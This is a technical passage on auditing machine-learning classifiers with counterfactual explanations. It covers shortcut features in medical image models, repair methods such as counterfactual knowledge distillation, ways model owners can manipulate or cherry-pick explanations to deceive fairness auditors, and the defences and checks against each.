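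For the X-rays, the panel suggested that the classifier was detecting the type of examination. Standard X-rays pass through the patient from back to front, while portable ones, often taken at the bedside, usually pass from front to back. Lang and colleagues call the problem underexposure in their abstract but over-exposure in their results, where they describe the images as darker. On film, more exposure makes an X-ray darker. An engineer testing the finding should therefore change the brightness rather than rely on either term.

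The retinal classifier predicted sex with an area under the curve of 0.94. Its score for male rose when the blood vessels of the choroid, the layer behind the retina, were more visible. Earlier research had suggested the opposite association. The panel thought that the men and women in this dataset might differ in short-sightedness or eye pigmentation. Lang and colleagues also present retinal differences between the sexes as a previously unknown and physiologically plausible finding. Either explanation could be right, and matching men and women on short-sightedness and pigmentation would be one way to find out.

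A panel can usually think of a reason for any association, so its explanations are weak evidence on their own. In the X-ray classifier for race, a higher collarbone lowered the score for a patient being Black. Higher collarbones are typical of bedside X-rays, and Black patients in the US are admitted to hospital more often, so the panel had expected the opposite result. It then pointed out that this dataset had relatively more white patients among its bedside images. That may be the correct explanation, but the panel would also have had an explanation for the opposite result. Retraining the classifier on data with the same racial mix in bedside and other X-rays would test the panel's explanation.

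The panels were also small. One ophthalmologist covered both kinds of eye photograph and one radiologist covered the chest X-rays, so nobody could measure whether two specialists would name the same signals. Six of the article's authors took part. The experts could not describe or explain some of the visible changes. Lang and colleagues aimed for an area under the curve of about 0.8, but the classifiers for high blood sugar and smoking reached only 0.70 and 0.71. The eyelid finding comes from one of these weaker classifiers. Lang and colleagues describe their method's output as hypotheses and say that it cannot establish causes.

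### Measuring how much performance depends on a feature

Before choosing a remedy, it helps to know how much of the model's performance would remain without the feature. *Removal via balancing* estimates this by reweighting the test images until the feature no longer predicts the label. Each image gets the weight

w = 1 / P(Y | A)

where Y is the image's true label and A is the feature. The share of performance that the feature explains is then

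share = (AUC − AUC after weighting) / (AUC − 0.5)

where AUC is the area under the curve and 0.5 is the result of guessing.

Suppose a test set has 100 images of men's skin, 60 of them with hair, and 100 of women's skin, 20 of them with hair. Of the 80 images with hair, 75% show men. Each of the 60 men's images gets a weight of 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33, and each of the 20 women's images gets 1/0.25 = 4, so each group's weights total 80. Among the images without hair, the weights are 3 for men and 1.5 for women, so each group's weights total 120. With these weights, hair no longer predicts sex. The AUC of a classifier that relied only on hair would fall from 0.70 to 0.50, and the share would be 100%.

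Researchers applied this method to neural networks that predict a patient's sex from dermoscopic images, a task with no obvious visual cues. The networks reached an average AUC of 0.78 on images from hospitals that had not supplied training data. The researchers used counterfactual pairs and other methods to identify seven candidate features, including hair, redness, rulers and the patient's age. Together, these features explained about 44% of the performance, and hair alone about 37%. By the formula, balancing hair would lower the AUC to about 0.68, and balancing all seven features would lower it to about 0.66. The networks therefore used other, unidentified information, or the labels for the seven features did not capture their full effect.

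A small share doesn't prove that a model ignores a feature. Stickers explained almost nothing, but only two test images contained one. Balancing also removes part of the effect of anything correlated with the feature, so the 37% may include other differences between hairy and hairless skin.

The researchers also tested whether knowledge of sex could harm a melanoma classifier. They selected training images in which melanoma was less common among women (odds ratio 0.5) and test images in which it was more common (odds ratio 2). The AUC on images from other hospitals was about 6% lower than when sex and melanoma were unrelated. Such reversals happen in practice, as the odds ratio ranged from 0.475 to 1.185 across the sources of the public ISIC collection.

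An auditor could use the share of a classifier's above-chance performance that a feature explains to decide whether to repair the classifier or abandon it. If balancing rulers lowers a melanoma classifier's AUC from 0.85 to 0.83, rulers explain about 6% of its above-chance performance, and it has probably learned enough from other features to be worth repairing. If the AUC falls to 0.60, rulers explain 71%, and the developers may do better to start again.

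### Restricting the model or collecting new data

The simplest remedy is to stop using the model where the feature causes errors. A clinic could use ModelDerm only on ordinary photographs to avoid its reversed response to pigment in dermoscopic images. For the X-ray classifier, Lang and colleagues suggest training separate models for the two types of examination, so that neither can base its predictions on the type. Both approaches require staff to know which kind of image they have. Hospital staff usually know how an X-ray was taken, but they may not notice that a laboratory has changed its stain.

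New data can remove the association itself if developers collect the missing combinations, which here are women without eyeliner and men with it. Photographing more patients at the same clinics would mostly add women with eyeliner and men without it. Lang and colleagues suggest asking people to remove make-up and jewellery before a photograph, but note that the people who later use the tool may not want to.

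If the dataset already contains a few images of the rare combinations, developers can rebalance it, but they first have to label which images contain the shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a common method that retrains only the last layer of a network, using equal numbers of images from every combination. The rarest combination therefore limits how many images developers can use. If a collection of 1,507 images has four combinations and the rarest has 117 images, they can use at most 4 × 117 = 468.

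### Turning experts' verdicts into training data

*Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) creates the missing combinations artificially. Bender, Anders and colleagues developed it while examining a classifier of ovarian follicles, the structures that contain egg cells (*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, 2023). Toxicologists count follicles in rats to find out whether a chemical harms reproduction. A growing follicle has more layers of granulosa cells around the egg than a primordial one and is usually larger. The counterfactuals changed the follicle's size but not its cell layers, which revealed that the classifier was using size. Heatmaps did not reveal this.

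The method has four steps:

1. Generate a counterfactual of a training image that the classifier assigns to the other class.
2. Show an expert both images and ask whether the class has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, add the counterfactual to the training data with the original image's label.
4. Retrain the classifier on the larger dataset and repeat.

Suppose the generator enlarges a primordial follicle until the classifier classifies it as growing. The follicle still has a single layer of cells, so the expert marks the counterfactual as false, and the software adds it to the training data as a large primordial follicle. After enough of these corrections, size no longer predicts the class so well, and the classifier has to learn other features. The expert doesn't have to know in advance that size is a shortcut or label the images where it appears.

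The 2023 version also added true counterfactuals, labeled with the new class. The later version discards them because, as Delzer and Bender explain, they mostly belong to combinations that are already common. The 2023 version continued each change until the classifier was 80% confident in the new class, since an image at the decision boundary would change the classifier little.

Developers need to know whether the repair is working. Accuracy on held-out data from the same source is misleading because those images contain the shortcut too. Bender and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in photographs where hair colour was strongly associated with an artificial feature, such as a copyright tag. The classifiers were almost perfect on held-out images of the same kind, but their accuracy fell to as little as 50%, which is chance, when the association was absent. The researchers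 therefore proposed *feedback accuracy*, the share of counterfactuals that the expert accepts as true. If an expert accepts 30 of 100 counterfactuals before retraining and 85 afterwards, feedback accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.85.

### How well the repairs work

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) compared CFKD with six alternatives, including the unrepaired classifier. It measured *average group accuracy*, the mean of the accuracies for the four combinations of class and shortcut. In the follicle data, a classifier that judged only by size would be right about 82% of the time, because most large follicles are growing and most small ones are primordial. Its average group accuracy would be 50%, because it would classify every follicle correctly in two of the combinations and every follicle incorrectly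 in the other two.

| Task | Shortcut | Unrepaired classifier | Best competing repair | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of an artificial square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer cells in tissue slides | Hospital's scanner and stain | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicle stage | Follicle size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

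CFKD came first on four of the five tasks, although it led by only 1.6 percentage points on hair colour. RR-ClArC beat it on the tissue slides by penalising the network for responding to a direction in its internal activations that represents the shortcut. Some competing methods require labels showing which images contain the shortcut, and they received perfect labels, which developers rarely have.

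CFKD also had an advantage, however, because most of its verdicts came from an *oracle*, another neural network trained on data without the artificial association. No real auditor would have one, and Bender and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that anyone with such data should train the model on it directly. The table is therefore better evidence that correct verdicts can repair a classifier than that experts would supply them.

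There is much less evidence on human verdicts. In the 2023 follicle experiment, the researchers judged three rounds of 100 counterfactuals themselves. Afterwards, the counterfactuals altered the granulosa cells instead of the size, but the team had no unbiased test set to measure the improvement. The 2025 comparison of teachers used only the artificial squares. A person's verdicts improved the classifier, while random verdicts reduced its performance to chance, so the improvement came from the verdicts and not just from extra images.

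A yes-or-no answer can also hide the classifier's reliance on a spurious feature when the generator entangles attributes. If a counterfactual enlarges a follicle and adds a layer of cells, its true class has changed and the expert should accept it. The classifier may have responded only to the size, but the verdict would still count as a success and raise the feedback accuracy. Asking experts to list every change before giving a verdict would at least record the change in size.

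A weak generator can make the repair fail. When Bender and colleagues replaced their generator with three older ones, the average group accuracy on the tissue slides was 48.4%, 50.8% and 55.3%, none higher than the 55.3% before repair. They attribute such failures partly to generators that favour changes covering few pixels or produce too little variety.

Delzer and Bender compared several repair methods again with little data and strong shortcuts, and found CFKD the most consistently effective. Bender is the method's lead author, so this is not independent confirmation. Delzer and Bender also warn that when rare combinations are almost absent from the validation data, developers can't reliably use those data to choose the best version of a repaired model. CFKD takes much more work when there are many classes, because it needs separate counterfactuals for each change from one class to another.

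### One verdict for each feature

If an expert needs ten seconds to judge each counterfactual, 2,500 verdicts take about seven hours. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz et al., 2026) reduces this work to one verdict per feature. Its software describes an image by a list of components, changes one component at a time and ranks the components by how many of the resulting counterfactuals reverse the classifier's decision. For each of the top components, a person looks at several pairs of original and counterfactual images and marks the component as either evidence for the class or a shortcut.

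One demonstration used a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars on railways. One component was automatically named "tracks", but the pairs showed that it stood for a central view along a receding track, not for rails in general. Another, named "bin", changed the body of the car and so was legitimate evidence. Someone judging by the names alone could have got both wrong. One round of retraining against the track component raised the average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about a fifth of the errors.

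A single verdict on a feature saves time only if the feature has the same meaning in every image. Redness in a photograph of skin may come from inflammation or from the camera's colour balance. If an expert marked redness as a shortcut, the classifier would learn to ignore it in both cases. Medical features like this may need a separate verdict for each image.

### Protecting a feature during training

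Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, use counterfactuals while a model is learning, without asking anyone to judge them. People decide only which features to protect, such as age. The training minimises

L = L_class + λ₁ · [s(x′) − s(x⁺)] + λ₂ · L_small + λ₃ · L_size

L_class is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. The function s is the model's score for the target class, x′ is a counterfactual made during training, and x⁺ is a real example of that class. The second term trains the model to score real examples higher than its own counterfactuals. L_small penalises the model if a change too small to matter alters its prediction, and L_size stops the scores from growing without limit. The λs set how much each term counts towards the total loss.

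The software protects age by giving the real example the same age as the counterfactual before comparing them. Suppose a lender's model has a score of a · income + b · age. The counterfactual has an income of 52.5 and an age of 30, and a real approved applicant has an income of 60 and an age of 50. Without protection, the second term of the training loss is −7.5a − 20b, so training can lower it by increasing a or b. With protection, the ages cancel and only −7.5a remains, so this term encourages the model to rely on income but not age. The usual penalty for wrong predictions can still teach the model to use age.

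Altmeyer and colleagues proved that protecting a feature reduces a model's relative sensitivity to it, but their proof covers only linear classifiers and relies on assumptions about the data. They then tested small neural networks on nine datasets. On a dataset of credit card clients, the median sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to 0.00. On another credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit, it rose from 0.16 to 0.71, and the model's ordinary accuracy also dropped substantially. Someone who protected age without checking the result could have released a model that depended on age more than before.

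Protecting a feature also doesn't stop the model from using other features that may carry the same information. A lender's model that makes little use of age can still use years of employment. Altmeyer and colleagues designed the method mainly for recourse, where the protected features are those that people can't change. An auditor would need a different list, because a model should ignore some features that people can easily change. For example, a classifier for low haemoglobin shouldn't use eyeliner.

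### Auditing the repaired model

The original audit no longer describes a model that has been corrected. Retraining can remove a classifier's dependence on one shortcut, but the classifier may then rely on another that also predicts the label. In an experiment on bowel cancer tissue, Bender and colleagues used CFKD to reduce a classifier's dependence on the strength of a stain. Its accuracy improved on images in which stain strength was not associated with the label, but they did not establish whether its new strategy made medical sense, which higher accuracy alone could not show.

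Feedback accuracy can't replace a new audit either, because it depends on the generator and the teacher that guided the repair. If the generator never changes hair, nobody can reject a counterfactual for changing it. An auditor should therefore use images from another hospital, experts who did not supply the verdicts and, where possible, a different generator. With Progressive Exaggeration or StylEx, the repaired model also needs a new generator. The repair may make counterfactuals harder to find, so the new audit may need longer searches. On a census dataset, the share of valid counterfactuals fell from 99% to 68% after counterfactual training.

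The auditor can compare the old and new models using shared reference cases and mixed pairs, as the dermatology audit did with its five classifiers. The experts should describe every difference they see, not just the feature the developers tried to remove. If the share of answers that mention differences in hair drops from 25% to 5%, but the share that mention differences in pinkness rises from 10% to 30%, the retraining may have replaced one shortcut with another.

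## When counterfactuals give a false account of the model

A counterfactual can be valid and realistic and still give an auditor the wrong idea of how a model works. As noted above, a generator can add changes that the model ignores, and a frozen feature never appears in the results. Other causes are harder to notice because the change reverses the decision. The change may work only in a small, accidental region of the input space. The model's owner may have trained the model so that the search returns misleading counterfactuals, or picked one convenient counterfactual out of many. A slightly different input or a retrained model may also give a different answer. Researchers have measured these problems mostly in small models of tabular data, not in models of medical images.

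### Counterfactuals with no real case behind them

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Among people with two missed payments, like the loan applicant, the forest approves those who earn more than 52,000. It also approves those who earn between 43,000 and 44,000, because of how a few trees happened to split the training data. The applicant earns 40,000, so her nearest counterfactual is an income of 43,000. This counterfactual is valid, and it is plausible because many people earn that much. But an auditor might conclude from it that the lender's threshold is about 43,000, when the forest still refuses applicants who earn 48,000.

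Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual *justified* if it connects to a real case that the model gets right. Formally, a counterfactual e is justified if the training data contain a correctly classified case a, and there is a continuous path h from a to e on which the model's label never changes:

f(h(t)) = f(e) for every t from 0 to 1, where h(0) = a and h(1) = e

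The counterfactual income of 43,000 is unjustified if every path from it to a correctly approved borrower passes through inputs that the forest classifies as refusals. A path may pass through any combination of feature values.

A computer can't check every point on a path, so Laugel and colleagues use a chain of points with only small gaps between them. Their test samples many points around the reference case, as far out as the nearest correctly classified training case with the other label. It retains the points that the model gives that other label and groups those linked by chains. A group is justified if it includes a real case. For the remaining groups, the test keeps sampling farther out until each group either reaches a real case or stops growing.

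They ran this test on five combinations of dataset and model. They then used three published methods to generate counterfactuals for the high-risk cases, in which more than a quarter of the nearby points with the other label were unjustified.

| Data and model | Cases with any unjustified points nearby | Justified counterfactuals in high-risk cases, by method |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 63–70% |
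| Artificial half-moons, random forest | 37% | 67–83% |
| Boston house prices, support vector machine | 29% | 93–100% |
| Boston house prices, random forest | 63% | 84–100% |
| Criminal reoffending, random forest | 81% | 94–98% |

The first column of percentages overstates the danger, because a case counts if it has even one unjustified point nearby. In the reoffending data, 81% of cases had such points, but no more than 6% of the counterfactuals were unjustified, even in the high-risk cases. The worst results came from a small textbook dataset of iris flowers.

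The risk of unjustified counterfactuals depends on the type of model. Logistic regression has none because it separates the classes with a single flat boundary, which leaves each class in one connected region. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training case has none either, because a straight line from any counterfactual to its nearest training case stays within the same class. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) links unjustified counterfactuals to overfitting and excessive generalisation. A follow-up study, *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning* (2019), found that less local explanations reduce the risk, so the nearest counterfactual is not always the best one to show an expert.

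An unjustified counterfactual is still faithful, since the forest does approve an income of 43,000, but it is a mistake to treat it as typical of the model. Discarding unjustified counterfactuals seems less risky for an audit than discarding those that make no medical sense. If the training data include melanomas photographed with rulers, a counterfactual that adds a ruler to a harmless mole will probably connect to one of them, so an auditor would keep this evidence of a shortcut.

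Laugel and colleagues designed their test for data with few features, and it requires the training data. An auditor without that data can keep changing the input in the same direction after the label reverses. In the example, the forest's decision changes back to refusal at 45,000. This suggests an isolated region but doesn't prove there is one, because a model may have learned from real cases that a feature helps only within a certain range, such as two to four years in a job.

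More recent work suggests that a model's accuracy is a poor indicator of the problem. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) shows that models with similar accuracy can place their decision boundaries differently relative to the data. In one model, a small change that reverses the decision may produce a case close to real ones, while in another it produces a case with few or no real ones nearby. Changing how a model is trained can also help. Altmeyer and colleagues report that their counterfactual training made counterfactuals more plausible and models more robust to adversarial examples.

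### Models trained to look fair

Auditors sometimes use counterfactuals to check whether a model treats two groups equally. They measure how far each refused applicant is from approval and compare the group averages. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models that pass this check while making approval much easier for one group to reach.

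A model's owner can exploit the way common methods search for counterfactuals. DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues usually start at the original record and improve the candidate step by step, so they can stop at a local minimum. The owner trains the model so that searches from the original records stop at distant counterfactuals, both for a favoured group and for everyone else. The owner also chooses one small shift to apply to every record in the favoured group, so that the search finds a much nearer counterfactual. In one illustration, the shift adds half a year to a man's age. An auditor who uses the original records finds that men and women are about equally far from approval, but the owner can apply the shift before generating advice for men and so offer them a much easier route to approval.

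Training has two stages. The first finds a small shift that leads the model to approve the favoured group's shifted records, while keeping the model accurate. The second holds that shift constant and adjusts the model until the two groups have the same average distance on the original records and the favoured group has a small distance on the shifted ones.

Slack and colleagues tested four search methods on two tabular datasets, using neural networks with four layers of 200 units. The largest effect was on data about crime in US communities, with Wachter and colleagues' search method. The average distance was 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for the others, but the shift cut the distance for the others to 1.8, a factor of about 20. In the other seven tests, the factor was between 1.8 and 4.5. The manipulated models were at most 3.3 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones.

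The manipulation was better hidden in some tests than in others. With DiCE on the crime data, the averages were 49.6 and 42.6, a gap that an auditor might notice. For one method on the credit data, the published averages of 10.5 and 14.0 are also far apart, although the gap reported in the paper is 0.06.

Filtering out implausible counterfactuals would not have helped much. Counterfactuals from the manipulated models were only slightly less realistic than those from ordinary models, as measured by how isolated each one was from real cases. The ones found after the shift were more realistic.

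Slack and colleagues tried three defences:

- **Starting the search from a noisy copy of the input.** With the search of Wachter and colleagues, the advantage from the shift fell from a factor of 20 to 1.2. The manipulated model's accuracy also fell to 75.3%, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary model, so hiding the bias became more costly. Random starting points helped less with DiCE, where a factor of 3.4 remained.
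- **Letting the search change fewer features.** The attack weakened as the researchers cut the number of features from 99 to 59.
- **Using a smaller model.** A network with a quarter of the parameters was much harder to manipulate, but its accuracy fell from 80% to 72%.

The first defence suits an auditor best, because all it needs from the owner is access to the model. Restricting the features could hide the dependence that the auditor is looking for, and the owner decides the model's size. The attack assumes that the owner knows which search the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues did not test whether a model trained to fool one search would fool another, so using several searches is a sensible precaution. Keeping the method secret might also help, but they point out that regulators often publish their tests for accountability.

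Other kinds of explanation have similar weaknesses. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews research on *fairwashing*, in which an owner uses explanations to make an unfair model appear fair. It covers a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when everyone can see the model's predictions, if the auditor relies on explanations produced after training. Auditors therefore need evidence that does not come from the explanations. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) formalises one source of such evidence, the auditor's existing knowledge of the task. For instance, a bank regulator could compare the model's decisions with its own records of repaid loans.

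### Choosing one counterfactual from many

An owner can also mislead an auditor without altering the model, through the explanation hacking described earlier. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender that refuses a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. The table shows two of the example's five counterfactuals. The distance divides a change in income by €10,000 and a change in age by five years, and counts a change of gender or job type as 1.

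| Counterfactual | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €28,000 and male | 2 | √(0.3² + 1²) ≈ 1.044 |
| Income of €26,000, permanent job and age 31 | 3 | √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.025 |

A lender whose rule is to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes must report the first, which reveals that gender matters. The lender can hide this by reporting the second and claiming that its rule was to minimise distance. Both rules are standard, so the auditor has no obvious reason to object.

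Hinns and colleagues define *cherry-picking* as reporting any counterfactual other than the one ranked first by the rule actually in use. An auditor sees only the rule the owner discloses, which the owner may have chosen after seeing the results.

Model owners have many counterfactuals to choose from. In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) applied 12 explanation methods to two models on each of 40 tabular datasets, producing over 192,000 explanations. They describe the disagreement between methods as "alarmingly high" and conclude that someone with several counterfactuals available can include or exclude the features they want. Disagreement depended mainly on the dataset and the type of counterfactual algorithm.

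Two of the 12 methods, SHAP and Anchors, do not produce counterfactuals. SHAP estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and Anchors finds a rule that keeps the prediction the same. We should expect some disagreement with these methods because they give different kinds of explanation.

Brughmans and colleagues note that disagreement between explanations does more harm when the parties have opposing interests, as a bank and a refused applicant do, than when they share a goal, as a doctor and patient usually do. But people who don't intend to deceive anyone also have to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna et al. (2024), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that data scientists often use ad hoc rules to do this.

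Counterfactual methods disagree partly because most of them don't find the best answer even by their own measure. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews proofs about how hard the search is. For combinations of several models and for most single models, with exceptions such as decision trees, finding the closest counterfactual is *NP-hard*, which means that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case as the number of features grows. Under certain assumptions, even getting close to the best answer is hard. Most of these results assume features with only two values and describe the worst case, so a particular search may still succeed. Even so, an auditor should take "nearest counterfactual" to mean the nearest one the search found.

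### Detecting a selective owner

Hinns and colleagues tested how easily an auditor with full access to the stated procedure could detect cherry-picking. They used DiCE to explain a random forest that predicts Americans' incomes. For each person, they ran the search with ten different *seeds*, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. The model's imaginary owner avoided counterfactuals that changed sex, relationship or marital status, but claimed to have chosen the ones with the fewest changes. The owner's choices were consistent with this claim for the first ten people, but inconsistent with it for eight of the first 100.

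At that rate, an auditor who sampled ten people at random would miss the deception 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰), and would need to sample 36 for a 95% chance of finding at least one inconsistency.

Scoring the quality of counterfactuals does not replace rerunning the procedure that generated them. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each covering the same 500 people. In each pair, one run could change any feature and the other could change only the non-sensitive ones. The restricted run changed fewer features on average in 25 pairs, so hiding the sensitive features made those explanations look better. This can happen because DiCE's random search stops at the first valid counterfactual it finds, and restricting the search can keep it from making unnecessary changes.

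An auditor who sees only the explanations can rarely prove anything, but may catch a false statement about the model. Suppose the owner claims to use a linear score with no terms that combine gender and income, but the counterfactuals show that being male helps applicants who earn less than €50,000 and hurts those who earn more. In such a score, being male would have the same effect at every income, so these counterfactuals must have come from a different model.

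Hinns and colleagues recommend that owners disclose the complete procedure, including the seeds and the amount of computing used, and that regulators set standards for each industry. For methods that rely on chance, they suggest fixing the seeds in advance or combining results from several seeds. A reproducible result still does not show that the owner reported every run.

Auditors can avoid much of this problem by generating the counterfactuals themselves. They can also search for one that changes only the sensitive feature, and they can show the experts a random sample of the valid counterfactuals.

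### Five kinds of counterfactual

Two explanations can also conflict because they are different kinds of statement. Amgoud and Cooper list nine properties that people might want from an explanation method and prove that seven combinations of them are impossible. They illustrate the types of counterfactual with a classifier that predicts where to take a friend, based on the weather and her favourite activity. The output is the beach whenever it is hot, the mountain on a mild day if she likes climbing or on a freezing day if she likes skiing, and the cinema otherwise.

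On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the choice is the cinema. A part of the input is necessary for that choice if changing it to anything else would change the result. No part of this input is necessary, because the choice would still be the cinema if the day were mild, if the friend liked climbing, or if the day were mild and the friend liked skiing. So a method that must answer with a necessary part of the input cannot guarantee an answer for every input.

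The table explains the five kinds of counterfactual that follow from the nine properties. The last three examples refer to the friend who likes reading on a freezing day.

| Kind | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Every input with this decision has this value | The choice is never the beach unless it is hot |
| Local necessary reason | Any other value would change the decision for this input | A climber on a mild day would not go to the mountain at any other temperature |
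| Global sufficient reason | No input with these values gets the original decision | Freezing weather and a love of skiing never lead to the cinema |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | The same, but every value is new to this input | Hot weather never leads to the cinema |
| Credulous sufficient reason | Putting the new values into this input changes its decision | If she liked skiing, they would go to the mountain |

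The last kind, which nearly all existing methods produce, is the weakest. A love of skiing changes the classifier's decision from cinema to mountain on a freezing day, but not on a mild one. The counterfactual is correct, but an auditor who concludes from it that skiers always go to the mountain has misunderstood the classifier. To find out whether a change has the same effect more widely, the auditor has to try it on other reference cases.

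These distinctions don't explain all the disagreement that Brughmans and colleagues found. Methods that produce the same kind of counterfactual can still rank the candidates differently, for example if one ranks them by the number of changes and another by distance.

### Small changes to the input or the model

If two almost identical photographs lead experts to name different attributes, neither result alone reliably describes the model. Experiments by Slack and colleagues show how large such differences can be, but the researchers trained their models to be unstable, so the results are a poor guide to ordinary models. In their simplest illustration, an ordinary model gave the same counterfactual from both starting points.

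An auditor can measure ordinary instability by repeating the counterfactual search on slightly altered copies of each reference case, such as a photograph with its crop moved by a few pixels. If the experts record less hair in one copy's counterfactual and darker pigment in another's, the auditor can count how often they record each attribute across all the copies instead of relying on one.

Retraining a model can also make a true counterfactual false. Suppose the lender updates its original formula and the constant changes from −2 to −2.1. The applicant's counterfactual income of 52,500 now scores −0.1, so the lender would refuse her.

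Artelt and colleagues give a formal definition of a counterfactual that survives such updates:

min over δ: θ(δ), such that h′(x + δ) = y′ for every h′ in the set of plausible models

Here δ is the change to the input x, θ(δ) is its cost, and y′ is the intended output. If retraining might move the lender's constant anywhere between −1.9 and −2.1, the applicant needs an income of 55,000 to be sure of approval. That figure is better advice for her, but an auditor who wants to know where the current model changes its decision needs the original 52,500. A robust counterfactual describes a group of models, so the audit report should identify that group.

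*Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* defines counterfactuals for groups of models that may disagree, with examples from law and healthcare. Such definitions could help an auditor distinguish input changes that alter the prediction in every retrained copy of a model from those that do so in only some.

Hinns and colleagues measured the effect of retraining by varying the seed of the random forest. The average number of changed features varied less when they changed this seed than when they changed the seed of the counterfactual search, so an auditor may blame the model for an inconsistency that comes from the search. However, averages over 500 people could hide large changes for individuals, and the experiment covered only one type of model and one dataset. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* shows that replacing only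 a network's final classifier, while keeping the features that the rest of the network extracts, can alter which counterfactuals are possible with little effect on accuracy.

The figures from Laugel, Slack, Brughmans and Hinns all come from tabular data, so they don't show how often these failures occur in images. The results of Amgoud and Cooper and of Artelt and colleagues are mathematical and don't measure how often the problems arise in practice.

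### Signs and checks

| Failure | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The counterfactual lies in an isolated region | Continuing the same change brings back the original label | Look for a chain of inputs with the same label that leads to a correctly classified training case |
| The owner trained the model to mislead the search | A tiny shift in the input brings one group much closer to approval | Start from noisy copies, use several search methods and compare the groups again |
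| Someone selected a convenient counterfactual | Other seeds or methods return counterfactuals that change a sensitive feature | Fix the selection rule and seeds in advance, and search for changes to the sensitive feature alone |
| The auditor mistakes one kind of counterfactual for another | A change that works for one case fails for others | State the kind of counterfactual and try the change on more reference cases |
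| The explanation depends on small details of the input | Nearly identical inputs give different attributes | Repeat the search on slightly altered copies and combine the counts |
| The explanation does not survive retraining | The counterfactual keeps its original label in the new model | Record the model version, and test several retrained copies with the search seed fixed |

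## Whether counterfactuals help people catch a model's errors

An expert may see nothing wrong in an accurate counterfactual from a faulty model, or suspect a fault when shown an accurate one from a sound model. The realism tests on retinal images and the agreement between dermatologists and classifiers can't show how often this happens, because nobody in those studies had to say whether a model was faulty. Many other user studies measured whether people understand, trust or like counterfactuals, rather than whether counterfactuals help them catch a model's errors.

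### Hits and false alarms

In a fair test, experts review a mix of faulty and sound models without being told which is which. Each faulty model has a planted shortcut that the researchers have confirmed. Flagging a faulty model counts as a *hit*, and flagging a sound one counts as a *false alarm*.

Suppose an expert examines 40 faulty and 40 sound models, and flags 30 of the faulty ones and 20 of the sound ones. The hit rate is 75% and the false alarm rate is 50%. A study that included only the faulty models would measure the hit rate but not the false alarm rate. False alarms matter even more when faults are rare. If 100 of 1,000 models are faulty, an expert with these rates would flag 75 faulty models and 450 sound ones, so only 14% of the flagged models would be faulty.

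To compare two kinds of explanation, researchers can combine the two rates into a measure of discrimination called d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50% and about 0.67 for 75%. An expert who flags both kinds of model equally often gets a d′ of 0. The numbers in the table are invented.

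| Explanation | Faulty models flagged | Sound models flagged | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 75% | 50% | 0.67 |
| B | 36 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 90% | 75% | 0.61 |
| C | 30 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 75% | 20% | 1.52 |

The expert finds more faults when using explanation B than when using A, but this is because they flag more models, both faulty and sound. Only explanation C improves the expert's ability to tell faulty models from sound ones.

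Experts should also name the feature they suspect. If a model relies on rulers but an expert flags it for how it responds to pigment, the hit is luck. Some experts should see only the predictions, to show how well experts do without explanations. With 40 faulty models, a hit rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Having more experts judge the same models would not remove the uncertainty from the choice of models. Progressive Exaggeration would need 80 generators, so such a test is practical only with methods that use one generator for many classifiers.

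As of October 2026, there seems to be no published study in which domain experts used counterfactuals to tell faulty models from sound ones. Adebayo and colleagues came close to this design, but did not use counterfactuals. The existing experiments mostly concern single predictions. Identifying a faulty model is a different problem, because faulty models are often right and sound ones sometimes make mistakes.

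### Radiologists and false positives

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, tested whether counterfactuals help radiologists recognise a classifier's false positives. Their method takes an autoencoder's compressed version of a chest X-ray, z, shifts it in the direction that changes the classifier's output fastest, then redraws the image:

x′ = D(z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z)

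Here D is the part of the autoencoder that redraws the image, f is the classifier, and λ sets the size and direction of the shift. A series of values for λ produces a short looping video in which the supposed disease fades.

Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, judged 240 X-rays that a classifier had labelled with one of six conditions. Half of the labels were false positives. The radiologists saw each case twice, once with three kinds of heatmap and once with the video and a heatmap made from it. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. A useful explanation should raise confidence in true positives and lower it in false ones.

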